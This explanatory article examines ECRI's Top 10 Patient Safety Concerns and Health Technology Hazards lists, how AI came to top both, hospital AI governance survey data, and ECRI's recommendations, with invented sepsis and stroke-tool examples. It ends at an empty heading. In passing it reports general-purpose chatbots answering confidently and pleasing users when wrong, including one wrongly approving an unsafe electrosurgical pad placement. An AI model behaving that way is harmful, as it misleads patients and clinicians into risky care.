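# ECRI's Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns and the governance of AI in healthcare

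## What is the Patient Safety Concerns list, and how does it differ from ECRI's technology hazards list?

ECRI is a US nonprofit that evaluates medical technology and advises healthcare organizations on patient safety. Each March it publishes the Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns (the Concerns list), a ranking of problems it thinks those organizations should work on in the coming year. ECRI writes it with the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which studies medication errors. ECRI also has an older annual ranking, the Top 10 Health Technology Hazards (the Hazards list), which covers only devices, software and other technology. The two are easy to confuse, especially in 2026, when artificial intelligence ranked first on both.

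According to ECRI's *About Us* page, a four-year-old boy died in 1963 when a defibrillator failed in an emergency room. Joel Nobel, a young doctor there, had pleaded for repairs. ECRI, originally the Emergency Care Research Institute, was founded in 1968. Its device-testing laboratory used human factors engineering, the practice of designing and testing tools around how people work and make mistakes. ECRI acquired ISMP in 2020 and now has a staff of about 250.

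ECRI and ISMP also run a patient safety organization (PSO), a federally certified body that collects confidential reports from healthcare providers and looks for patterns in them. The reports cover adverse events, which are harms caused by care rather than illness, and near misses, which are errors that could have hurt someone but didn't. ECRI's *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns 2024* (2024) put the PSO's database at nearly six million events. By August 2026, ECRI was citing more than eight million reports.

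The Hazards list goes back to 2008, while the Concerns list was only in its second edition in 2015. In most years, the top item on the Concerns list was not about technology. According to ECRI's *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns* page, the top concern was missed and delayed diagnoses in 2020, racial and ethnic disparities in 2021, staffing shortages in 2022 and the pediatric mental health crisis in 2023. In 2024 it was the difficulty of moving newly trained clinicians into practice, and in 2025 it was the dismissal of concerns raised by patients and families.

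### How ECRI and ISMP choose the ten concerns

Staff at ECRI and ISMP first nominate topics and support each one with evidence. The kind of evidence can differ greatly between nominations. ECRI's *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns 2026* (2026) mentions published research, trends in the event reports that reach the PSO, analyses of what caused particular events, alerts about faulty devices, accident investigations, lessons from consulting work, and research requests, which are questions from clients. ISMP contributes reports from two national programs, one for medication errors and one for vaccine errors.

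ECRI and ISMP first asked ECRI's members for nominations for the 2024 edition. For the 2026 edition, they also asked the public.

A team of ECRI and ISMP experts from several disciplines then reviews the evidence and judges each topic on five criteria:

- Severity is how seriously the problem would harm patients if it occurred.
- Frequency is how likely the problem is to occur.
- Breadth is how many patients it would affect. A mix-up of two syringes usually hurts one person, while a bad setting in hospital software can reach everyone on a ward.
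- Insidiousness is how hard the problem is to recognize or to put right. Staff see a patient fall. They may never find out that someone misread a scan.
- Profile is how much pressure the problem would put on the organization.

Severity, frequency and breadth can be combined into an ordinary estimate of expected harm, which is the chance that a problem occurs multiplied by the number of people it affects and how badly it hurts them. Insidiousness affects that estimate indirectly, because a problem that nobody notices goes on doing damage. Profile reflects how much pressure a problem puts on a hospital, which may have little to do with how many people it injures. There is a case for including profile in a report for hospital leaders, who have to deal with the pressure as well as the injuries, but it means that a topic can rank higher for reasons other than danger to patients.

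Outsiders can't tell how much profile matters in practice, because the 2024 and 2026 reports don't give the topics' scores, the weight of each criterion, or the way the team combines five judgments into one ranking. The choice of method can change the order a good deal. In an invented example, with marks out of five in the order above, a new technology gets 5, 2, 2, 5 and 5 because it could do grave harm, is not known to do so often, is hard to spot and is widely discussed. A familiar problem gets 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2. The new technology ranks higher if all five marks are added, 19 to 16, but the familiar problem ranks higher if only the first three, which go into expected harm, are multiplied, 64 to 20. Both calculations are compatible with the method as ECRI describes it.

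An outsider therefore can't reproduce the ranking, and a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean that more harm was measured. A topic's rank also depends on the other topics considered that year. It can move from fourth place to first because the problem got worse, because the topics above it dropped out, or because the team came to see it differently.

In August 2026, five months after AI took first place on the Concerns list, ECRI said that healthcare has no central way to track how often AI tools produce wrong or misleading outputs, or how often those outputs reach a patient. It had surveyed 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is small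 and most respondents look for problems as part of their job, so the percentages don't show how often AI fails. The 35% who were unsure fit ECRI's view that AI errors are hard to recognize.

ECRI announced at the same time that its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential channel for reporting device problems that dates from 1972, would take reports of suspected AI errors. In November its president, Marcus Schabacker, said that the first reports had begun to arrive, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Such reports can reveal that a problem exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is because they depend on somebody noticing an error and choosing to report it. ECRI ranks failure to recognize and report harm no. 5 on its 2026 Concerns list. In the 2024 report it cited a federal survey in which 33% of clinicians with less than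 a year in their workplace had voluntarily reported a safety event, compared with 50% of those with six to ten years' experience.

ECRI leaves hospitals to set their own priorities among the ten concerns. It says no organization can address all ten at once, and tells readers to work out risk scores for their own circumstances and compare their practices with its recommendations. The scorecard it offers for this requires a login.

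### Where the two lists differ

The two lists differ most plainly in scope. The 2026 Concerns list includes problems that don't involve a faulty machine, such as the loss of rural healthcare, cuts in federal funding, inadequate pain treatment for women and emergency departments that hold patients because no bed is available. ECRI bases the list on what it calls total systems safety, which means preventing harm by redesigning the whole system of care instead of correcting individuals. It applies the same thinking to the Hazards list, but each item there has to start with a technology. ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) defines a hazard as a fault, a design feature or a way of using a device or system that could put patients or users at risk in some circumstances. It covers only generic hazards, those that come with a type of technology, and leaves out problems with a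 particular model or supplier.

ECRI publishes the Hazards list without ISMP as co-author, though its medication safety staff contribute. Engineers, scientists and clinicians nominate topics based on their own investigations, laboratory tests and hospital visits, the literature, and problem reports. Staff from across ECRI and its affiliates then choose the ten with help from external advisors. ECRI does not mention external advisors when it describes how it makes the Concerns list.

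The two lists' criteria overlap heavily. The Hazards method also uses severity, frequency, breadth, insidiousness and profile, with some changes of wording ("public profile" there covers publicity, media reports and the attention of regulators). It adds preventability, meaning whether people can take practical steps now to avoid the problem or reduce the risk. Every hazard must be preventable to some degree, and ECRI writes that any one of the other criteria can then be enough to justify including a topic. Taken literally, this means a preventable hazard could make the list on publicity alone. ECRI is also more candid about how it chooses the Hazards list, saying that the topics are not necessarily the most frequent problems or the ones with the worst consequences, and that the selection "reflects our judgment" about what needs attention now.

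ECRI does not use preventability as a criterion for the Concerns list, although it said in 2024 that all ten topics were in areas where organizations could make meaningful change. That description fits barcode scanning better than the federal budget cuts on the 2026 list, which hospitals can prepare for but are unlikely to prevent.

ECRI publishes the Concerns list in March, while the release month of the Hazards list has varied. ECRI dated the 2019 Hazards edition September 2018 and the 2023 edition January 2023. The 2025 edition was out by early December 2024, and the 2026 edition appeared in January 2026. As of December 5, 2026, ECRI had not announced a 2027 edition.

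ECRI writes the Concerns list mainly for people who run healthcare organizations. Tahoe Forest, a California hospital district, reprinted the whole 2026 report in a packet for its board. The Hazards list is for more technical readers, and ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2025* page lists device manufacturers and regulatory agencies among its users. ECRI wants manufacturers in particular to engineer hazards out of their products, which it holds is always better than training people to watch out for them.

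Anyone can download the full Concerns report, including its recommendations, though some of the linked tools are for members. For the Hazards list, the public can get a free executive brief with about a page on each hazard, but the detailed descriptions and step-by-step recommendations are available only to members.

### AI on both lists

The table lists the AI entries by edition, with the Hazards list first within each year because it comes out earlier. It covers the Hazards editions of 2021 and 2024 to 2026. It omits 2022, when the top hazard was cyberattacks, and 2023, when it was gaps in recalls of home medical devices, so any AI entry lower on those two lists would be missing.

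| Edition | List | Rank | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Hazards | 8 | AI in medical imaging and patients whom its data leave out |
| 2024 | Hazards | 5 | Insufficient governance of AI used in medical technologies |
| 2024 | Concerns | 4 | Unintended consequences of technology adoption (AI is one part) |
| 2025 | Hazards | 1 | Risks with AI-enabled health technologies |
| 2025 | Concerns | 2 | Insufficient governance of artificial intelligence in healthcare |
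| 2026 | Hazards | 1 | Misuse of AI chatbots in healthcare |
| 2026 | Concerns | 1 | Navigating the AI diagnostic dilemma |

The 2021 hazard concerned only software that helps read medical images. This software learns from past images and may work poorly for groups of patients who rarely appear in them.

By 2024 ECRI had shifted its attention to the organizations that use the software. It identified insufficient AI governance as a hazard that could lead to inappropriate care decisions. AI governance here means a healthcare organization's policies, roles and checks for selecting, testing, using, monitoring and withdrawing AI tools. The shift matters because a tool that works as its maker intended can still do harm if a hospital hasn't tested it on local patients or made anyone responsible for switching it off.

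For 2025, ECRI widened the hazard to AI-enabled health technologies in general and ranked it first. AI had spread from imaging to diagnosis, documentation and appointment scheduling, and ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* explicitly included systems that regulators do not treat as medical devices. Even a scheduling tool can affect who gets care and when. ECRI warned of false or misleading results (hallucinations), quality that varies between patient populations, and bias that a model picks up in development and then perpetuates.

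The 2026 hazard is narrower still and has a different subject, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* cites an OpenAI analysis which found that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information. Nobody has validated these products for healthcare, and they are not regulated as medical devices. They generate text by predicting likely sequences of words, and ECRI argues that they sound confident and tend to please the user even when the answer is unreliable. For example, in electrosurgery, a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with an electric current, and a pad on the patient's skin carries the current safely out of the body. In its own testing, ECRI asked a chatbot whether the pad could go over the shoulder blade. The chatbot's answer was yes, and following that advice would put a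 patient at risk of burns.

One wrong answer shows that the danger is real, and ECRI says it found others, but neither the press release nor the public brief gives an error rate. The results also provide little evidence about products made for health, because ECRI deliberately tested only common general-purpose chatbots, according to *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, a summary from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency for patient safety. ECRI excluded products such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, which draws on medical journals and is open only to physicians.

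AI governance was a named topic on the Hazards list in 2024 and became a separate topic on the Concerns list in 2025, under almost the same title. AI also ranked first on the Hazards list a year before it ranked first on the Concerns list. A plausible explanation is that ECRI's device specialists encounter new technologies first, in the laboratory and in problem reports, and their work then becomes evidence for the broader list. Nominators' sources include device alerts and evaluations, and ECRI includes both the 2024 and 2025 hazard entries among the resources for its 2026 concern about AI in diagnosis.

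AI ranked first on both lists in 2026, but the two rankings are not independent evidence that AI is the greatest danger in healthcare. They come from the same organization, use similar criteria and share a reporting network.

The two lists are still useful for different things. The 2026 chatbot hazard covers a patient at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain and decides not to see a doctor. The 2026 concern is about diagnosis by clinicians, so it covers a radiologist who accepts a wrong reading from a specialized imaging tool, which the chatbot hazard does not. The Hazards list also has room for specific defects, such as the dangerously low default alarm limits on anesthesia machines (no. 6 in 2025), that are too narrow for a list covering all of healthcare. But a culture of blame that keeps staff from reporting errors, or a shortage of people to check a machine's output, doesn't fit naturally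 on the Hazards list.

### What ECRI sells, and its rules on independence

ECRI has a commercial interest in hospitals taking these problems seriously. It sells memberships that include the full Hazards report. ECRI's *Advantages of Working with the Device Evaluation Program* (2021) reported more than 5,000 members and clients, including hospitals, insurers and government agencies. The 2026 Concerns report promotes ECRI's Patient Safety Advisory Services alongside its explanation of how the list was chosen. The page that advises organizations to adopt AI policies links to an ECRI tool for writing them, which requires a login.

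ECRI now mainly sells advice on safety and technology. In April 2026 it spun off its hospital spending and product recall businesses as a separate company, Staritas, with investment from the private equity firm Accel-KKR, as Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI spins out healthcare supply chain division into Staritas* reported. In December ECRI (2026) announced a contract from the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use.

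ECRI answers doubts about its motives by pointing to conflict-of-interest rules that it says it has enforced since 1971. Its *Conflict of Interest* page says that ECRI takes no grants, gifts, finder's fees or consulting projects from medical device or drug companies, and no advertising from anyone. Employees may not own shares in such companies, and ECRI checks their federal tax returns to make sure. ECRI does let manufacturers comment on test methods and review results before it publishes its device evaluations, but that program is separate from the two lists.

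These strict rules address the worry that ECRI might go easy on a manufacturer, but not the opposite worry that ECRI, which sells help with safety problems, gains when those problems look pressing. Nothing in the lists shows that this incentive has distorted the ranking of AI, and ECRI could sell advice on most of the other concerns too. But readers can't check, because the scores are unpublished. The rules were also written before the current market developed, and they refer to device and drug companies, which don't include makers of general-purpose chatbots.

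## Why did ECRI rank weak governance of AI second in 2025?

ECRI argued that healthcare organizations were adopting AI faster than they were setting up oversight, and that the resulting errors would be hard to notice and so hard to correct. The argument is plausible, but the number ECRI used to show that oversight was missing is much weaker, because it probably rests on five people who said their organization had an AI policy. Later, far larger surveys suggest that most hospitals using AI do some checking, though many check only part of what they use.

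### The comparison with electronic health records

In 2024, ECRI included AI in a broader concern, "Unintended Consequences of Technology Adoption", which it ranked fourth. ECRI first discussed electronic health records, the software that replaced paper charts. Healthcare organizations adopted them widely without fully appreciating what could go wrong, and ECRI linked this to serious risks, including injury and death. It also described the burden on clinicians, citing a study in which outpatient physicians spent more than five hours using the records for every eight hours of scheduled patient time.

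ECRI worried that AI would repeat the pattern. It accepted that AI had worked well in areas such as medical imaging, but repeated its 2021 warning about patients left out of the training data. It also listed poor transparency, threats to privacy and uncertainty over who is liable when something goes wrong.

The comparison has held up well on speed. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that generative AI, which produces new text and other content, spread faster than electronic records did between 2011 and 2014, when large federal incentives supported their adoption. AI may also be harder to track than a records system, because it often arrives as a feature of software the hospital already has. In 2025, 74% of the hospitals using predictive AI got at least some of it from their records supplier. Hospitals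 using any AI applied it to an average of about nine of 16 listed tasks, so there is no single installation to review.

### ECRI's argument in 2025

In 2025 ECRI treated the lack of a committee and policies for AI as a safety concern in itself, after recommending both among its remedies in 2024. Few of the technical concerns were new. The main change was ECRI's claim, in *Ensuring Safe AI Use in Healthcare* (2025), that many organizations have no clear policies for overseeing AI.

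ECRI argued that organizations start using AI before they decide who will test and monitor it. Some tools were trained on poor data, or on data from patients unlike those they now assess, so they make mistakes, which may affect some groups more than others. ECRI warned that such errors could lead to misdiagnosis, wrong treatment, injury or death, according to Radiology Business' *‘Insufficient governance of AI’ is the No. 2 patient safety threat* (2025). Staff may then have "difficulty determining when events are attributable to AI" (quoted in MedTech Dive, 2025). Digital Health Insights' *AI governance shortfalls among top patient safety risks for 2025* (2025) explained that staff can't correct a mistake at its source if they can't trace it to the tool. ECRI added that organizations without governance may face more liability.

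Suppose a hospital buys software that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developer trained it mostly on data from younger people. An older patient with sepsis gets a low score, so a nurse checks on her less often and treatment starts six hours late. Staff record the incident as "delayed treatment" and don't mention the score, because nobody realizes it was wrong. The software keeps scoring other patients the same way. If the hospital had first tested it on past patients' records, someone might have noticed that it missed sepsis in older patients.

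The strongest part of the argument is that AI errors can be hard to trace. Hospitals normally learn from mistakes when staff report them and managers look for the cause, and that won't work if nobody can see the cause. But this also makes the argument hard to test, because reports of AI errors would be rare whether the tools were dangerous or safe.

The claim about liability is less obvious, since a patient's lawyer may find it as hard as the staff do to spot what the AI did. The legal risk is probably greatest when the lawyer does discover the tool during a lawsuit and the hospital has no record of testing it.

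ECRI acknowledged that it can be hard to write policies that keep up with such fast-changing technology. One health system's chief technology officer doubted that his organization would ever have such a policy, telling the researchers whose survey ECRI cited that "as soon as we create a policy, it is out of date". This is a good reason not to write rules around particular products, but organizations should still decide who approves a tool and who checks it afterwards, because those questions stay much the same when the technology changes.

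When ECRI announced the list in *‘Dismissing Patient and Caregiver Concerns' Tops Annual List of Patient Safety Threats* (2025), its president, Marcus Schabacker, talked about clinicians who don't listen to patients. The announcement mentioned AI governance only in the ranking itself. Schabacker had spoken about AI when it topped ECRI's 2025 Hazards list, saying that its promise "must not distract us from its risks", according to Healthcare IT News' *A new risk atop ECRI's annual health tech hazards list*. He was warning about the technology itself rather than a lack of oversight.

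### Where the 16% came from

To support the first step of its argument, ECRI said in its summary of the 2025 concern that only 16% of hospitals had systemwide AI governance policies in 2023, crediting the trade news site Fierce Healthcare. The site's article, *Health systems struggle to put AI governance policies in place*, reported on a survey of 35 leaders from 34 health systems. The survey was conducted by KLAS Research, a health technology research firm, and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a large health system in Pittsburgh. UPMC's *AI Oversight of Growing Interest to Health Care Executives* (2024) dates the survey to October and November 2023.

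According to HealthExec's *How are hospitals navigating AI’s complexities?*, 65% of respondents answered no when asked "Does your organization have a systemwide governance policy for AI usage and data access?" Another 19% answered no but had broader policies that cover AI, and 16% answered yes. Those percentages fit 31 answers, split 20, six and five. Even if the 31 had been a random sample of health systems, the true share with a systemwide policy could easily have been from about 7% to 33%.

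Radiology Business fairly described the figure as 16% of hospital executives surveyed. The survey can't support a claim about 16% of hospitals, because it didn't count hospitals. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) puts the number of nonfederal general hospitals at 4,376, so 16% would mean about 700 hospitals with a policy. A health system may own anywhere from one hospital to dozens. If the big systems wrote their policies first, the share of hospitals with a policy was higher than the share of systems.

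Some organizations that answered "no" still had people in charge of AI. Almost 20% of respondents said their organization had at least one committee of senior leaders overseeing it, though Fierce Healthcare noted that many such committees left out front-line physicians. Some organizations were waiting for federal rules before writing their own. Others lacked people who could evaluate AI for clinical use, or had more urgent priorities.

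The survey reasonably suggests that written AI policies were uncommon at the end of 2023, but it doesn't show much more. Better evidence existed by the time ECRI published its list in March 2025. That January, Paige Nong and colleagues had published an analysis of a 2023 national hospital survey in Health Affairs. According to Everson and colleagues' summary, slightly less than half of the hospitals using predictive AI consistently tested it on their own patients' data. This figure is less dramatic, but it would have supported ECRI's point much more reliably.

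### How many hospitals check their AI

The same national survey, which the American Hospital Association runs every year, is still the best source. The federal health IT office, ONC, published the 2024 results in September 2025. About half of the hospitals responded (2,253), and ONC weighted the answers to represent the whole country. The results cover predictive AI, meaning models that estimate things such as a patient's chance of sepsis or of missing an appointment.

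Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% had tested it for accuracy on their own data, 74% had tested it for bias, and 79% had evaluated or monitored it after putting it into use. Two-thirds had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI, and only 3% did not name anyone as accountable.

These figures are much higher than 16%, but they include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. The share of hospitals that had tested most or all of their models was 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, and 58% monitored most or all of them. Most of the hospitals that didn't report any testing said they didn't know whether it had been done. They made up 15% of all respondents for accuracy and 21% for bias. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested the AI for bias, the hospital's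 governance is weak even if someone has.

Everson and colleagues found that in 2024, 47% of hospitals with predictive models applied all three checks to most or all of their models, and 33% applied none of the checks that widely. That 33% includes hospitals that checked some of their models.

It is also unclear how well the committees work. Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one group as accountable for evaluating AI, which may mean that several people look at each tool or that each group leaves the job to another. In a survey by the market research firm Black Book, 33% of hospitals said unclear ownership between departments was slowing their progress (HIT Consultant, 2025). Much of the work of health systems' governance groups is finding and vetting vendors, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. Vetting is important,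 but it takes place before the tools are used with patients.

### Which hospitals are furthest behind

The national averages hide large differences between types of hospital. The table uses ONC's 2024 figures. Its first column gives the share of hospitals of each type that use predictive AI. The other columns give the share of those hospitals that carry out each check, and these values match ONC's totals for hospitals that check most or all of their models.

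| Type of hospital | Uses predictive AI | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
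| Nonprofit | 80% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |

Independent hospitals do worst on every check, and they are falling further behind. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those that belong to systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. Money is probably part of the reason. Advisory Board (2025) reported that in a Black Book survey of 182 hospital leaders, small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance, compared with 6.8% in large health systems.

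The high scores of for-profit hospitals should be read with some caution, because if a chain sets one policy for all its hospitals, a single decision at headquarters is counted many times.

Independent hospitals also use much less AI, so the two groups have similar shares of hospitals with poorly tested AI. Multiplying the columns shows that about 21% of hospitals in systems and 22% of independent hospitals use predictive AI without testing most of it for accuracy, or at least without reporting that they do. An independent hospital that uses AI is more likely to need help with governance. But more than two-thirds of hospitals belong to systems, so a regulator who dealt only with independent hospitals would miss most of those with poorly tested AI.

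### Generative AI

In the next round of the national survey, Richwine and colleagues found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI by 2025 and 77% used generative AI. They describe the 77% as more than double the previous year's figure, but the 2024 figure counted only generative AI built into the electronic record. On that narrower measure, use nearly doubled in a year, from 32% to 61%. The most common use was software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the doctor's notes.

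Much less is known about how hospitals check these tools. In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the American Hospital Association asked hospitals how many of their generative AI tools came with information about their development and testing, but Richwine and colleagues don't report the answers. They report that critical access hospitals, which are very small and remote, were about as likely as others to use generative AI after adjusting for other differences, although these hospitals had lagged behind in using predictive AI. Generative AI is therefore reaching hospitals with less practice in testing.

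Everson and colleagues looked at hospitals that were using generative AI in 2024 or planned to within a year. The most careful hospitals, which applied all three checks to their predictive models, were 12 percentage points less likely to have started already than those that applied only one. But hospitals that applied none were also slower than those that applied one, so less care did not always mean earlier adoption.

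Smaller surveys give very different answers depending on what they count as governance:

- In March 2026, 27% of clinicians said their organization had published a policy on generative AI, according to TechTarget's *Survey* (2026). Some of the others may work under a policy they haven't heard of, though such a policy can't do much good.
- Black Book found in late 2025 that 29% of hospitals had AI policies in force and another 48% were drafting them.
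- In a 2025 survey of 233 health systems, nearly 70% of finance chiefs reported some governance, but only 17% of systems had both a mature governance structure and a complete AI strategy, as Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* (2025) reported.

The Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS, whose earlier survey produced the 16%, surveyed another small group of health system leaders in 2026. The announcement from UPMC (2026) gives no new figure for systemwide policies, but it reports that 92% of organizations test outside AI tools before using them and that 63% call their AI strategy developing or ad hoc. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* describes testing methods that range from formal test cases to limited pilots, and only 11 of the 25 respondents said they had a data platform or other environment for testing. Some said it was difficult to check AI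 inside a vendor's product or to try it on their own data.

"Insufficient" is still a fair description, although most hospitals now have some governance in place. It fits independent hospitals best, because most of those using predictive AI don't report testing most of their models even for accuracy. Hospitals in large systems usually have a committee and test for accuracy, but more than a third don't report checking most of their models for bias or monitoring them after deployment. There is too little evidence on generative AI to say that any type of hospital governs it sufficiently.

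## What does ECRI tell healthcare organizations to set up?

ECRI wants organizations to put a committee in charge of AI, write a policy that covers each tool from its first test to its retirement, train staff, tell patients when AI is used in their care, and collect reports of errors. These steps are sensible, and ECRI has recommended most of them since 2024. But ECRI leaves open the decisions hospitals may find hardest, such as how accurate a tool must be and who can switch it off. Nobody seems to have shown that hospitals that take these steps harm fewer patients.

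ECRI sorts its advice into four categories: culture, leadership and governance; patient and family engagement; workforce safety; and the learning system, which is how an organization finds and corrects its mistakes. The table compares the three editions. Its 2025 column relies on summaries by Radiology Business, Digital Health Insights and MedTech Dive, which may leave out some items.

| Step | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
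|---|---|---|---|
| Multidisciplinary committee | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Written AI policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing on the organization's own past data | Yes | Not mentioned | Not named |
| Checks after deployment | Yes | Regular review of outcomes | Monitoring, as part of the policy |
| Informing patients | Answer their questions | Disclose AI use and obtain consent | Disclosure, consent and opt-out clauses |
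| Recording AI use in diagnosis | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Reporting AI events | Staff report unusual results | Reporting system, with training on what to report | Training, investigation and work with manufacturers |
| Critical-thinking training | No | Not mentioned | Yes |

The American Hospital Association's summary *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) counts 14 recommendations in the 2026 edition. A hospital could follow all 14 without ever testing a tool on its own patients' scans. ECRI probably still supports this kind of local validation, since it lists its earlier AI entries as resources. But someone who reads only the latest report will miss this step, which may be the most useful one.

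### Culture, leadership and governance

In 2024, ECRI said the committee should include people from leadership, clinical services, human factors engineering, clinical engineering, patient safety and risk management. They evaluate new technology and identify its risks. Together, they can catch problems that a department head buying a tool alone could miss. For example, a clinical engineer may know that the tool can't read images from the hospital's older scanner, and a human factors specialist may notice that its alerts appear on a screen nobody watches.

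The committee also has to decide what the tool is for. A panel that ECRI held in February 2025 advised defining the problem and the measures of success in advance, according to Schluth's write-up. Francisco Rodriguez-Campos, an ECRI device specialist, recommended measuring performance before the tool arrives. Otherwise the hospital can't tell whether the tool works better than the old process.

The 2024 policy covers testing before and after deployment, risk assessment, the investigation of problems, and maintenance for as long as the tool is in use. Testing has to continue because performance can drift when the patients, equipment or imaging methods change. Another panelist, Jim Martucci, pointed out that tools cleared by a regulator still need this testing. He suggested judging a tool's risk by how ill the patients are and by whether the tool informs a decision or makes the diagnosis itself.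 In 2025 ECRI added a clear chain of escalation, so that staff with a concern know whom to tell.

The 2026 edition also tells organizations to have staff document when they used AI for a diagnosis and how it affected their thinking. In the sepsis example above, that note would have led an investigator to the misleading score. ECRI doesn't say how detailed the note should be, and clinicians already spend much of their day on records. A hospital could have its software log the AI's output automatically and ask the doctor only whether the output changed the diagnosis.

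ECRI also announced a seven-point plan, from a separate position paper on AI, in *Harnessing AI for Better Health*. The seven recommendations in its *AI in Healthcare Applications and the Potential for Preventable Harm* are probably the same plan or close to it. They go further than the annual lists on suppliers. ECRI wants hospitals to insist on knowing the size, diversity and sources of the training data, and how well the tool performs under ideal conditions. It also wants independent bodies to do the testing, whereas in 2024 it told organizations to test tools on their own records. An outside laboratory can be more impartial but doesn't have the hospital's patients to test on.

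### Patient and family engagement

Each year ECRI has asked organizations to do more to inform and involve patients. In 2024 it asked only that staff be ready for questions about privacy, accuracy and bias, and that they consult patient advisory councils about digital tools. By 2026 it wanted organizations to disclose AI use and to obtain informed consent before using generative AI in a diagnosis or uploading a patient's information to an AI system. ECRI also says consent agreements should let patients opt out, and clinicians should make time for patients' concerns.

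Disclosure is meant to prevent AI from affecting patients' care without their knowledge. It may also help catch errors, because patients who know that software drafted their visit notes have a reason to check them.

The consent rule is hard to apply. Almost every clinical AI tool processes patient information, so the clause about uploading could cover a sepsis score that runs on every patient record in the hospital. AHA's summary also omits the word "generative," which extends the rule to any AI that supports diagnosis. Patients can easily opt out of note-taking software because the doctor can type the notes instead. Opting out is much harder when the AI is built into the scanner, and ECRI doesn't say what should happen in that case.

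### Workforce safety

ECRI asks for human factors assessments of how an AI tool fits into people's work, because a tool that passes a laboratory test can still fail on a busy ward. The 2026 edition says that these assessments should happen before the tool goes into use. In 2024 ECRI also told organizations to watch for staff shortages, burnout and mental overload, which can lead people to rely on AI too much. This advice is useful because hospitals may buy AI when they are short of staff.

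ECRI recommends that managers monitor staff satisfaction with a tool and investigate any concerns. Satisfaction is a poor measure of safety, though, because staff may like software whose mistakes they don't notice. ECRI also recommends a just culture, in which staff can report honest mistakes without fear of blame. ECRI has a commercial interest in this advice too, because it acquired The Just Culture Company in 2024.

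### The learning system

In 2024 ECRI advised organizations to validate an AI tool locally by running it on their own historical data before using it, to look for poor or unequal performance, and to keep looking afterwards. In 2026 it instead asked them to focus on health equity at every stage of adoption, but did not specify a test.

ECRI's 2026 recommendations give more attention to training. They call for organizations to teach staff to report AI errors and near misses, and to assess doctors' diagnostic reasoning and critical thinking regularly. ECRI hopes to keep clinicians from accepting wrong answers or losing their own skills. It also tells clinicians to defer to their own judgment and seek second opinions when they question an AI-aided diagnosis. Seeking a second opinion is the better advice, because the tool will sometimes be right and the doctor wrong.

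Four of the 14 items in 2026 are about training clinicians, although ECRI prefers fixing systems to fixing individuals. Even a doctor with excellent critical-thinking skills can't know that a tool misses more strokes in one group of patients unless somebody has measured it.

### An invented example

Suppose a hospital tests a stroke-detection tool on past brain scans that include 100 strokes. The tool finds 90 of them, which looks good overall, but the hospital finds a problem when it divides the results by patient group.

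| Patient group | Strokes | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| B | 25 | 19 | 6 | 76% |
| Both | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

With only 25 strokes in group B, 76% is a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 89% for group B and 87% to 98% for group A. The hospital can be more certain that a gap exists than of its size. If the tool were equally good in both groups, six or more of the ten misses would fall in group B only about once in 70 tests, though a hospital that compares many different groups will find such gaps by chance more often. To estimate the figure for group B to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 280 strokes from that group, or more than 1,100 strokes in total with this mix of patients.

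**The committee** decides whether to use the tool. It should find out how many of the same 25 strokes radiologists caught without the tool. If they caught 24, relying on the tool would be dangerous, but if they caught 17, it might help even group B. The committee also needs the number of false alarms, which requires testing the tool on scans without strokes. It could reject the tool or wait for more scans from other hospitals. In this example, it allows the tool only as a second check, after a radiologist has read the scan as usual.

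**The policy** should contain a minimum score, chosen before the test so nobody can lower it to fit the result. If the minimum is 85% in every group, Group B falls short, but its true score could still be above 85%, so the policy also has to specify what happens when there are too few cases to be sure. It should also require another test in six months and after every software update, and name someone who can turn the tool off.

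**The training** teaches radiologists that an "all clear" from the tool is less reliable for patients in group B. The tool missed about one in four strokes in group B, compared with one in 19 in group A.

**The reporting system** records strokes that the tool missed and someone found later, along with the tool's output and software version. A reviewer can then see whether the tool keeps missing strokes in group B. To calculate a new detection rate, the hospital has to review all its confirmed strokes, not just these reports.

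### Why AI events are hard to report

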